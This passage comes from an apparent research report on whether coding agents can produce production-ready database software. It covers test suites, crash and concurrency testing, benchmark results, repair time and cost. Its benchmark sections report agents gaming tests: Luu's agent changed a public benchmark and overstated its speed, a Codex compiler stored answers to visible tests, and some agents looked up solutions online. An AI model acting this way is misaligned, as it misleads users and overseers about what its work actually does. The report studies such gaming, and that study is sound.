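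A forecaster could correct for this if they knew how much more likely successful teams are to publish. The correction uses odds, the number of successes for each failure. The published odds here are 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Successful teams are 16 times as likely to publish (80% compared with 5%), so the true odds are 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, or 20 successes for every 80 failures. But nobody knows the real ratio. If successful teams were only four times as likely to publish, the same 20 reports would imply a true success rate of 50%.

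There are signs of this bias in the eight cases. Cursor's old swarm struggled to build SQLite, and Lin described this in an article about a new swarm that succeeded. Lin also mentions in a footnote that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went into "runaway spirals" and that Cursor replaced it. Carlini had given the compiler task to earlier Claude models, and the first ones could barely produce a working compiler. At first, Sumner didn't expect the Bun rewrite to work. If he had given up after a week, he would have had much less reason to write a long article about it.

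Four of the eight projects also come from companies that sell coding agents or belong to one that does: two from Cursor, one from Anthropic and one from Bun. Their figures may well be accurate, but these companies have a commercial reason to choose tasks that suit their products and to publish their best results. They can also afford to spend $165,000 on a project that might fail.

None of these eight projects produced software fit for real users within a working day, even though selection bias makes agents look better than they are. vinext had a customer within about a week, but it could leak login sessions. Bun took 11 days to pass its tests and another five weeks to reach Claude Code's users. However, most of these programs are much bigger than an IndexedDB library, and several were never meant for production. Many of the projects also used models that are now several versions old. The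 table therefore doesn't rule out building a production-quality IndexedDB library in a day, but it includes no example of an agent doing anything similar.

The benchmark figure of about 60% remains the better starting point for estimating the chance of passing every hidden test, because benchmarks include failed runs. The chance that the same library is also safe to use with real data the same evening must be lower. DoltLite passed 87,000 tests on its first afternoon, but more than three weeks later it could still lose data a user had saved.

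## Does passing the tests make a database ready for production?

Like DoltLite, VibeSQL was written by AI agents and passed its tests before anyone could rely on it. Its documentation reports a perfect score on about 5.9 million tests from SQLLogicTest, the suite Cursor used. Like Cursor's perfect score, this result provides no evidence about crashes.

pgrust is an AI-assisted Rust version of Postgres, a database that runs on servers. In June 2026, Malis, in *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, announced that it also passes Postgres's isolation tests, which check how simultaneous transactions affect each other. pgrust's documentation counts more than 46,000 matching queries. Even so, the announcement calls it "not production-ready yet."

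The perfect score is partly due to the original code. According to Vonng's *rewrite pg in rust*, a conversion tool first translated Postgres's C code into Rust, and the result could already run the core tests. Claude then rewrote it in roughly a thousand pieces. The work took 13 days and produced 2.4 million lines.

### What a database owes its users

A conformance suite uses a database through its normal interface, on a machine that is working properly. The market-stall shop needs several things that such a suite can't check, or checks only lightly:

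- If the tablet loses power, no sale is left half recorded.
- Two pages selling the last teapot at the same moment can't both succeed.
- Finding one order among a million doesn't take much longer than finding one among a hundred.
- A damaged file or malicious input produces an error, and doesn't expose or destroy other data.
- A new version of the library can open files that an old version wrote.

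It is easy to overlook that a new release must work with databases saved by earlier ones. If version 1.1 of an IndexedDB library fixes a mistake in how it translates keys for SQLite, records saved under version 1.0 may be in the wrong place, and searches will miss them. All the tests would still pass, because each one starts with a new database. To catch the problem, the developer has to keep database files from every release and open them with the next one.

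*ontogeny recapitulates the relcache*, a blog post about an experiment in which Claude acted as a database, calls a storage engine that is right 99.9% of the time "a data corruption engine with good manners." At that rate, a shop that takes 10,000 orders would have about ten wrong ones, and nobody would know which.

### A power cut between two writes

When Ada buys a shop's last teapot, the database has to update two places in its file, the list of orders and the stock count. If the power fails after it writes the order but before it writes the new count, the database will have Ada's order after the restart but still show one teapot in stock, so the shop can sell the same teapot again.

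SQLite normally prevents this with a second file called a rollback journal. Before it changes the database, it saves in the journal what it would need to undo the change, and waits until that information is on the disk. If the power fails halfway through the sale, the next program to open the database uses the journal to undo the partial change.

SQLite has to wait because an operating system usually keeps new writes in memory for a while and may send them to the disk in a different order. Without the wait, the changed database could reach the disk before the journal. A power cut at that moment would leave half a sale in the database and no way to undo it.

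An ordinary test would not detect the missing wait. It saves a sale, reads it back and compares the two. The operating system can serve the read from memory, so the test passes whether or not anything has reached the disk. Closing and reopening the database doesn't help, because the operating system is still running. DoltLite's misplaced pointer was this kind of fault, which is why SQLite's tests didn't catch it.

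Cutting the power once tests only one of the states a crash can leave the file in. If four writes are waiting in memory when the power fails, any combination of them may have reached the disk, so the file can be in 2⁴ = 16 states. A normal run always ends with all four writes on disk.

A library that stores its data in SQLite inherits this protection but can still misuse it. If it saves the order and the stock count in two separate SQLite transactions, a power cut can leave only one of them saved, even though SQLite worked correctly. Firefox's looser rule allows a power cut to lose a whole recent transaction, but not to leave a sale partly saved. Nobody seems to have checked whether Lawson's build splits related changes across transactions in this way.

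### How engineers look for these faults

The usual way to test for power cuts is crash injection. Engineers replace the code that reads and writes to the disk with a simulated disk that they can stop at any point. The test stops it after the first write, damages or discards any writes the disk hadn't confirmed, and reopens the database. The sale must be either complete or entirely absent. The test repeats this after the second write, the third, and so on.

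Fuzzing covers input that nobody thought to try. Crashes are easy to spot, but catching a wrong answer requires a check, such as comparing it with a second database's answer or testing a rule that must always hold. In the shop, for example, teapots sold plus teapots in stock should always equal teapots delivered.

Timing faults are harder to reproduce. Two transactions of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and each run of an ordinary test tries only the one that happens to occur. In deterministic simulation, a test program controls the clock, the disk and the order of every step, and derives all its choices from one starting number. When a run fails, rerunning it with the same number reproduces the failure, so an engineer can study a bug that might otherwise appear once in a million runs.

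Jepsen, a set of tools by Kyle Kingsbury, tests databases that run on several machines. It sends many operations at once, breaks network connections, records every reply and then looks for contradictions. For example, if the database confirmed the sale of the last teapot to two customers, no order of the two sales could explain both confirmations. IndexedDB is easier to check than most databases because the W3C specification fixes the order of transactions that write to the same store. A test can rerun the same transactions one at a time in that order and check whether the final contents match.

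### SQLite's standard

SQLite's developers publish an account of their testing, last updated in April 2026. They count about 155,800 lines of code in the library and 590 times as much test code, or about 92 million lines. Their library count is roughly twice the ProgramBench figure, presumably because the two counts include different things.

| Test system | Scale | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TCL tests | 51,445 test cases, many run repeatedly with different settings | Everyday development |
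| TH3 | 50,362 test cases, expanded to 248.5 million tests before a release | Exercising every branch of the core code |
| SQL Logic Test | 7.2 million queries | Comparing answers with four other databases |
| dbsqlfuzz | 500 million to a billion inputs a day | Malicious queries and damaged files |

The tests make the core code take both paths at every branch, a point where the program can go one way or the other. To check the tests themselves, the developers use a script that changes the branches in the compiled program one by one and checks that some test fails each time. If no test fails, either the branch is useless or the tests have a gap.

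Many of SQLite's tests simulate a failing computer. One group repeats an operation, making the first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on until the operation finishes without reaching the simulated failure. Others do the same with disk errors and crashes. Some combine the two, making the disk fail while SQLite is recovering from a crash.

Before each release, the developers also go through a checklist of about 200 items by hand. They sometimes find a problem even though the test passed, because someone looked at the output and asked whether it was right.

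Production quality can't mean having no bugs, because even SQLite's testing doesn't catch them all. SQLite's developers credit one researcher, Manuel Rigger, with finding many cases in which it computed a wrong answer, most of them obscure. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) cites a testing tool that found 35 such bugs in five databases, including one that had been in Postgres for 20 years.

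SQLite's developers think full test coverage probably isn't worthwhile for a typical application, but is justified for a database because it "remembers" past mistakes. Their level of testing is right for an agent that writes its own storage engine, but would be excessive for a few thousand lines of code on top of SQLite, where the tests can focus on how the library uses the engine.

### Correct but slow

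In an analysis from early 2026, an AI-written Rust version of SQLite worked, but it took thousands of times as long as SQLite to find a row by its key, one of the most basic things a database does.

A slowdown that large usually means the database reads the whole table instead of using its index. Suppose the shop has a million orders, with 100 to a page of the file. An index is a tree, and if each of its pages points to 100 others, three levels are enough to reach any order, because 100³ is a million. Reading the whole table takes 10,000 page reads instead of three, more than 3,000 times as many. With ten orders, everything fits on one page and the two methods are equally fast, so small tests don't reveal the fault. Lawson's 2.5-fold slowdown is much less worrying if, as he suspects, it comes from a slow timer, because the slowdown wouldn't get worse as the table grew.

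Giving the agent a speed benchmark to beat may improve only its benchmark score. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop for a month to write a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. Its instructions were not to tailor the engine to the benchmark. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one. On a second benchmark that the agent hadn't worked on, the engine was 10 times slower, and some searches took too long to finish.

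Luu then told the agent that a hidden benchmark existed, and the gap there shrank to 2.4 times slower. But the original claim was also wrong, because the agent had changed how the public benchmark ran. After a correction, its engine was 1.5 times slower there as well. A later version returned the number of matches for one search without reading the text. Luu wrote this up quickly and warns that the figures may contain further errors, but the pattern is clear enough. Someone other than the agent should time a database at several sizes, up to the largest that real users would have, and check how quickly the times grow.

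### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification already requires.

The visible tests for a SQL database check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all three in one query, such as joining employees to departments, grouping them by department and keeping only the large groups. The researchers subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the "reward hacking gap." Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

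Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with all three outer loops the researchers used, including a plain loop similar to Lawson's. The choice of loop made more difference for Codex and for OpenCode, an open-source agent run with several other models, but no loop closed the gap between visible and hidden scores.

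The table gives examples from the study, including a new test of Anthropic's C compiler.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | The agent wrote each feature separately, so grouping couldn't find columns from a join |
| C compiler by Codex, earlier version | 53% | 43% | Real but unfinished |
| C compiler by Codex, selected version | 97% | 0% | It looked up stored answers to the visible tests |
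| Anthropic's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected |

In the most blatant case, Codex's second compiler, the agent ran the visible test programs through a real compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The outer loop kept this version over the genuine one because it scored higher on the visible tests. Such deliberate cheating was rare, though. Most of the gap came from missed edge cases and features that didn't work together, so "reward hacking" is a misleading name for much of it. The agents' work was incomplete, and the visible tests didn't detect what was missing.

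Larger programs had wider gaps. For programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the gap never exceeded 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached as much as 100 points. Overall, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. Lawson's library, at about 4,400 lines, would belong with the small programs. But size predicts the gap only loosely. The researchers note that some small programs have difficult interactions between features, and IndexedDB certainly has them.

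Weaker models also had wider gaps, which suggests that today's best agents would do better than those in the study, which used GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably narrow the gap, and in some setups it widened.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. The database result is encouraging for IndexedDB, though it comes from only 11 hidden tests, so nine points is about one test. Anyone building IndexedDB this way could add tests in which a cursor moves through an index while one transaction fails and another waits, and should keep some of those tests hidden.

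### Can agents write the missing tests?

Agents write poor tests unless someone directs them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about quality rates the tests agents write by default between worthless and marginally useful. The people who praise these tests had usually done almost no testing before.

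Luu's alternative comes from Centaur, a chip design company where he worked for about a decade. The company had about as many test engineers as designers, and roughly 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests, mostly new random ones. Few engineers reviewed each other's code, yet Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He thinks the same approach suits agents because they write more code than people can review.

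For most projects, a fuzzer written by an agent finds real and often serious bugs within minutes. Luu still considers these fuzzers bad because they miss basic cases that even a hasty human would include. A fuzzer for the shop might try thousands of strange customer names but never delete an order while a cursor is pointing at it. Agents write much better fuzzers when given good instructions. One developer who tried this with a colleague found bugs in the three main browsers and in the HTML specification.

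Agents also report bugs that don't exist. Having other agents check each report independently removes many of these, and so does requiring a demonstration of the failure. But Luu hasn't found a way to keep an agent's testing on track without outside feedback from a person or from real use. At his company, agents turn customers' support requests into fixes and new tests, but a one-day-old library has no customers to send such requests.

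The strongest evidence that agents can check their own work comes from formal proof. Lao and Trummer had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 write database engines and mathematical proofs that the engines answer queries correctly. A fixed program translates each SQL query into a precise statement of the permitted results. The agent can't change that statement, and a separate checker rejects any engine whose proof is incomplete.

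Suppose the shop wants to count orders above $50. The code goes through the orders with a counter, and the agent has to prove that after *i* orders

counter = number of the first *i* orders that are above $50.

Before the code processes any orders, the count and the number of orders above $50 processed so far are both zero. They stay equal after each order because the code adds one to the count exactly when that order is above $50. The final count is therefore right for any list of orders. Testing can only show that it is right for the lists someone tried.

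One set of agents produced an engine that can answer any query within a defined part of SQL. It cost $1,229 and has about 104,000 lines, 68% of them specifications and proofs. It ran a standard set of queries 1.27 to 3.4 times as fast as two established databases. For comparison, proving that the 8,700-line seL4 operating system kernel is correct took about 20 person-years.

The researchers also used the same model to run a rival system that checks its code only by testing. They found wrong answers in 16 of its 28 query programs. One failed on an order with 70 items because the code assumed that no order had more than 64. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers searched for data that would break the rival, but one of the failures also occurred on the benchmark's original data.

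The agents' proofs cover reading data, which is the part of a database that ordinary tests already cover best. They don't cover updating it. Queries can run in parallel only because they share data that none of them changes, and the proofs assume that the operating system and hardware work correctly. The proofs therefore don't cover a power cut, or two customers trying to buy the last item at the same time.

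A proof is also of little use if it proves the wrong statement. If developers have a model write new definitions for each problem, someone has to check those definitions every time. *Whiel* (2026) describes a platform that reduces this work with reusable definitions. For IndexedDB, someone would first have to translate the W3C specification into mathematics. If they copied the mistake that Ladybird's developer found in it, an agent could write a valid proof for a library with the same bug.

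### Three quality thresholds

How much of this evidence a library needs depends on what people will use it for.

| Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Usable in a prototype | It passes most of the conformance suite and works in the application that needs it |
| Publishable as a package | It passes nearly all the applicable tests and hidden tests that combine features, with known failures listed; someone has measured its speed at realistic sizes, fuzzed it and checked that upgrades keep old files readable |
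| Trusted with data | It has also passed crash tests at every write and checks of simultaneous transactions; an expert has reviewed how it stores data; real users have run it in stages |

Lawson's build is probably good enough for a prototype. If it loses the data, the developer deletes the file and starts again.

A package has to work for strangers who use it in ways its author didn't expect, and fixing a prototype's bugs may not be enough to achieve that. *5th April 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes a library of SQLite tools that began as an AI-written prototype. The prototype worked well as a demonstration but had no coherent design, so it was rewritten from scratch. The second version took much longer and involved far more human decisions. IndexedDB is an easier case, because W3C has already designed the interface and SQLite handles the storage.

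Some of the evidence that a library can be trusted with people's data takes little time to gather. If a library survives *n* random simulated power cuts without losing anything, its true failure rate is below 3/*n* per cut, with 95% confidence. Suppose 10,000 shops each have one power cut a year. To be that confident of fewer than one damaged database a year on average, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a loss. At a tenth of a second each, those take 50 minutes. An agent could write and run such a test within the working day, but the test would only find faults that the simulated disk can produce.

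Evidence from real use can't be gathered faster in the same way. Chromium's engineers are moving IndexedDB onto SQLite in stages because they expect some problems to appear only on users' machines. An agent could therefore finish a library in a day that is safe for real data, but nobody would yet be as confident in it as they are in SQLite. A forecast that the code will be good enough by the end of the day is much more likely to come true than one that also requires proof by then.

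## How much human repair does the code need, and can it be maintained?

A library that isn't production quality when the working day ends can still be useful if a person can fix it quickly. Repair time is the number of hours a competent person needs to bring the agent's code up to the required quality. The strict reading of the forecast allows an hour or two, and the loose reading allows a week.

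Changing the faulty code is often the quickest part of a repair. Suppose the market-stall shop's cursor sometimes skips an order after the page deletes another one. Correcting the code that stores the cursor's position might take five minutes, but someone might need an afternoon to notice the missing order, find that code, check whether indexes have the same fault and write a test that will catch the fault if it returns.

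To measure repair, researchers usually have a reviewer read the agent's work, decide whether a project could accept it as written, list the faults and estimate how long the fixes would take. They rarely time a complete repair. Most of these studies use pull requests, which are proposed changes to an existing project. The people responsible for the project, called maintainers, either merge the changes into it or ask for corrections.

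### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was an early comparison of how often an agent's code passes tests and how often it is ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

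| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

All 15 had at least three of these faults. Except in the first row, the code that passed the tests was hardly better than the code that failed, though four pull requests are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

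The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. The researchers estimated these times by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without making the repairs, and METR calls the estimates very rough.

Some of the flaws that agents leave in code are minor. One of METR's published examples is a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's code counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero, which is impossible. Users wouldn't notice, but a later programmer might spend a few minutes wondering what the check is for.

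In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the code. It came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good human work often fails a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

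Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Some rejected changes were just untidy, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which suggests that quality problems decrease as models improve.

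METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, but each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR says the result doesn't show a basic limit on what agents can do. The changes were very small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions.

OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request may also be too strict and reject valid solutions, because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem in 27 tasks and found it in one.

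### FrontierCode

METR's studies used models that are now old. The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards for merging code into scoring rules. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks.

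An attempt scores zero if it breaks a "blocker," a rule that a maintainer would refuse a change for breaking. Any other attempt gets a score based on all the rules, including minor ones about style and readability.

Many of the rules cover things that ordinary tests can't check. For example, the graders run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, and those tests have to fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. Other rules limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges whether the code is readable.

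One task shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. The agent had to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will get there. An IndexedDB library could have the same weakness if the agent wrote the code for translating keys twice, once for object stores and once for indexes. A programmer might correct one copy and miss the other.

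Opus 4.8 had the top score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and nearby code has the same bug, the agent is expected to fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
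| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Opus 5.5 lost 9 points on the harder version and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. The choice of model therefore matters much more for large, loosely described work than the older scores suggest.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out two weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's own tests, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*.

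The share of mergeable changes is at least as high as these scores, because an attempt that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. If Opus 5.5's successful attempts averaged 90%, it cleared all the blockers in about 51% of attempts (45.5 ÷ 0.9). That would mean the best agents produce an acceptable change, by a demanding standard, about half the time.

The scores don't measure how many hours of repair the code needs. A person could fix the split warning in a minute or two, while a missed security flaw might take days, but either can reduce an attempt's score to zero. Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, although agents don't score well on its benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that runs get a zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

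Results on private work are similar. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

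### Repairing a library of 4,400 lines

A new library is easier than these tasks in that it has no house style to violate and no older features to break. But nobody has read any of it, and it is hundreds of times longer than a 17-line fix.

Reading alone takes a while. DoltHub's reviewer, who had six years' experience with similar code, needed a couple of days for DoltLite's 23,000 lines. At that speed, a library the size of Lawson's would take about three hours:

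16 hours × 4,400 ÷ 23,000 ≈ 3 hours.

If review counts as repair, an agent can't meet the strict limit of an hour or two unless its owner trusts the code without reading all of it. Forecasters should therefore specify whether review counts.

If a person would need four weeks, or 160 hours, to write the library, METR's early estimate puts the whole repair at a third of that, or 53 hours, which is more than a working week. Current agents almost certainly need less help, because the estimate comes from a much weaker model and many of the faults were missing tests and documentation, which an agent can add when told to. DoltLite's reviewer also expected Claude to quickly fix most of the specific problems he found. A person who hands the fixes back to an agent mainly spends time finding faults and checking the results.

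Nobody seems to have timed such a repair for an IndexedDB library. The table gives rough guesses for a library that one of the best current agents wrote and that passes nearly all the applicable tests.

| Required quality | Human time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Usable in a prototype | Up to an hour | Trying it in the application |
| Publishable as a package | One to two days | Reading the code, sorting the remaining failures, checking speed and upgrades |
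| Trusted with data | About a week, followed by a staged release | Expert review of storage, crash tests, overlapping transactions |

The time in the middle row could fall to a few hours if the owner asked for the speed and upgrade tests at the start and had separate agents look for faults overnight. The time in the last row is harder to reduce because someone has to decide which failures the tests should simulate.

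### Changing the code later

Repair time covers only the first version. After that, someone has to update the library without breaking it as Node.js changes, users report bugs, and browsers add features such as getAllRecords.

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 unusually difficult updates to 29 software systems, which average 2.4 million lines of code. For each update, the agent gets a proposal of about 5,000 words that the project's community wrote before making the change. The proposal describes the aim and the general design, and the agent has to work out which parts of the system to alter. The human-written versions changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files on average.

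The best agents, both running Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks. One averaged 58 minutes per task and the other about three hours, so the extra time didn't help. The faster one passed 52.7% of the tests for new behavior, which means it often built only part of a feature.

Agents failed most often because they didn't find all the code that needed changing. When the researchers gave three agents the relevant files and interfaces from the human solution, their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. Even then, none completed more than 34% of the tasks.

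The study is a poor guide to maintaining a small library. Lawson's library has 4,400 lines, less than 0.2% of the size of the average system in the study, and an agent can read all of it before changing anything. The results would be more relevant to a browser company trying to fit an agent's IndexedDB code into an existing browser.

LoLBench also gives agents other people's code and a single attempt at each task, so it can't show whether an agent's own code becomes harder to change as the agent adds to it. The public builds offer some evidence. New features kept breaking old ones in Anthropic's C compiler, which had reached 100,000 lines. But vinext went from a one-week build to a beta in about five months, with experienced developers in charge.

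Good tests make later changes safer, but agents don't yet write them reliably. In the test-writing part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, an agent gets an existing project with important tests missing and a general description of what they should cover. It has to decide what to test, write the tests and follow the project's conventions. The top models scored under 45% on the 90 tasks. Scale Labs revised the benchmark after models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 began looking up the original developers' work.

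The Web Platform Tests reduce this problem for IndexedDB because they already cover most of the behavior exposed to web pages. The agent or its owner would still have to write tests for crashes and upgrades, where mistakes do the most harm.

### An expert's three months on syntaqlite

Lalit Maganti spent three months building syntaqlite, a set of SQLite tools, with AI. According to Willison's account, the prototype worked but had no coherent design, so Maganti rewrote the tools from scratch.

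A reviewer who added up the time to fix each fault in the first version could have badly underestimated the repair, because every function might work as intended while the program as a whole remains too awkward to extend. The expert then spends time deciding what the parts should be and how they should fit together, which an agent can't settle by running tests.

An IndexedDB library is less likely to need this kind of rewrite, because W3C has already designed the interface and Lawson mostly liked how the agent had organized its code. He did find that the code lacked references to the specification, but an agent could probably add them in an hour or so.

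### Rebuild it or maintain it?

Some programmers argue that agent-written code doesn't need to be maintainable. If an agent can write a library overnight for $7, the library's owner can add a feature by changing the specification and having an agent write everything again, probably with a better model. Nobody would need to understand the old code. Lawson reasoned similarly when he decided not to release his library as a package.

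In its 2025 study, METR considered a milder version of the argument, that documentation and tidy code may matter less to AI systems because they write faster than people and have more memorized knowledge. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and tidy code seem generally useful as projects grow. METR's objection is weaker for a codebase of a few thousand lines, which an agent can read in full each time.

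Rebuilding works best when there is no stored data to preserve. A rebuilt *fake-indexeddb* could arrange its records differently without anyone noticing, because it keeps them only in memory.

When a shop has three years of orders on its tablet, though, every rebuilt version of the library has to read the files that earlier versions wrote. The owner can write down the file format and test each rebuild on old files, but then has to maintain the format and those files, even if the code needs no maintenance.

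A complete rewrite could also break other people's programs that depend on details that aren't in any specification. A web page might check for a particular phrase in an error message, or work only because two events happen to arrive in a certain order, and a rewrite could change hundreds of such details at once. IndexedDB users have more protection than most because the public tests cover so many odd cases.

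Rebuilding also throws away part of the evidence that the old version was safe. Suppose each new build has a 90% chance of containing no serious fault that the tests miss. The chance that five builds are all safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the owner instead makes five small repairs, each with a 98% chance of causing no such fault, the chance that all five are safe is about 90%. These percentages are invented, and careful testing could narrow the difference, especially if the owner turns every user-reported bug into a permanent test.

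The owner can maintain different parts of the library in different ways. If the tests are good, an agent could safely rewrite the event system or the argument checks whenever that takes less work than repairing them. The code that translates keys and writes records to disk is a small part of the library, and it makes more sense to keep that part stable, document it well and have a person review every change.

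## How do the time and cost compare with a human team's?

A few days of repair is little time if people would need months to write the same library, but it is substantial if they would need only two weeks. Estimates of the human effort differ by a factor of roughly ten or more.

### How long people take

Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on open-source code, dates fake-indexeddb's repository to April 2015. The project has had 15 contributors over ten years, but most of them did very little. Ecosyste.ms' *@clintharris/fake-indexeddb*, which seems to predate Lawson's recent work on the project, lists 436 changes by 14 people, one of whom made about 95% of them. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ujjwalguptaofficial/JsStore committers* shows the same pattern for JsStore, a library that adds SQL-like commands to IndexedDB. One of its 11 contributors made about 97% of the 1,235 changes.

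Neither project has a record of the hours worked. If each change to fake-indexeddb took two to four hours, the 436 changes took about 870 to 1,740 hours in total. That includes years of maintenance, so the first working version took much less time.

A traditional way to estimate effort is COCOMO, a formula that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. For a small team working on a familiar kind of problem, it gives

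effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05.

For the 4,395 lines that Lawson's agent wrote, the COCOMO formula gives 2.4 × 4.395^1.05 ≈ 11.4 person-months, or about 1,730 hours at 152 hours per person-month. For gotree, which has 16,000 lines, it gives about 44 person-months, but Epoch AI thinks one engineer could rebuild gotree in 2 to 17 weeks, or four months at most.

The two estimates imply very different working speeds, about 19 lines per working day for COCOMO's 44 months and 190 to 1,600 for Epoch's range. Boehm fitted COCOMO to projects from the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers had slower computers and far fewer libraries to build on. COCOMO also covers design, testing, documentation and management. An engineer rebuilding gotree can skip much of that, because the materials Epoch AI supplies serve as a precise specification. Epoch's range is also only an estimate,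 and nobody seems to have timed a person doing the job.

Epoch's range is the better guide because IndexedDB also comes with a specification and tests. Scaled down to 4,395 lines, that range is about 22 to 187 hours. The upper half seems more realistic, because IndexedDB's rules on timing and cursors are harder than most of gotree's commands. The philosopher Toby Ord reads a rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer off a METR chart. At that rate, the full range would cost about $2,600 to $22,400, compared with $207,000 for COCOMO's estimate.

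Few professional teams now work without AI, so the fair comparison may be with an engineer who uses agents. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among days when a core contributor's changes were added, the share with more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

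### What an agent run costs

AI companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). An output token usually costs about five times as much as an input token, but input still makes up most of an agent's bill because the software resends the whole session to the model at every step. The bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length, as Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

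Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of code, test results and comments. Over 200 steps, the model reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 20 million tokens,

although only 200,000 of them are new. A session of 400 steps would need 80 million. Two separate sessions of 200 steps would need 40 million, so the fresh sessions in an agent loop save money as well as preventing context rot.

Caching makes the rereading much cheaper, because the AI company stores the text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 to store a million tokens for five minutes, $0.20 to read a million stored tokens, and $20 per million output tokens.

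One published eight-hour run with Claude Opus 4.6 used about 233 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens, and cost $170. Opus models cost $5 and $25 per million at the time, a rate that eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) says lasted from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Without caching, the run would have cost

233 × $5 + 1.5 × $25 ≈ $1,203.

For the cost to fall to $170, about 99% of the input must have come from the cache, leaving 2.8 million new tokens. The table uses this split to price the same run on other models. The GPT and DeepSeek prices come from Amplifying's *Coding Models Index*.

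| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $3,608 | $510 |
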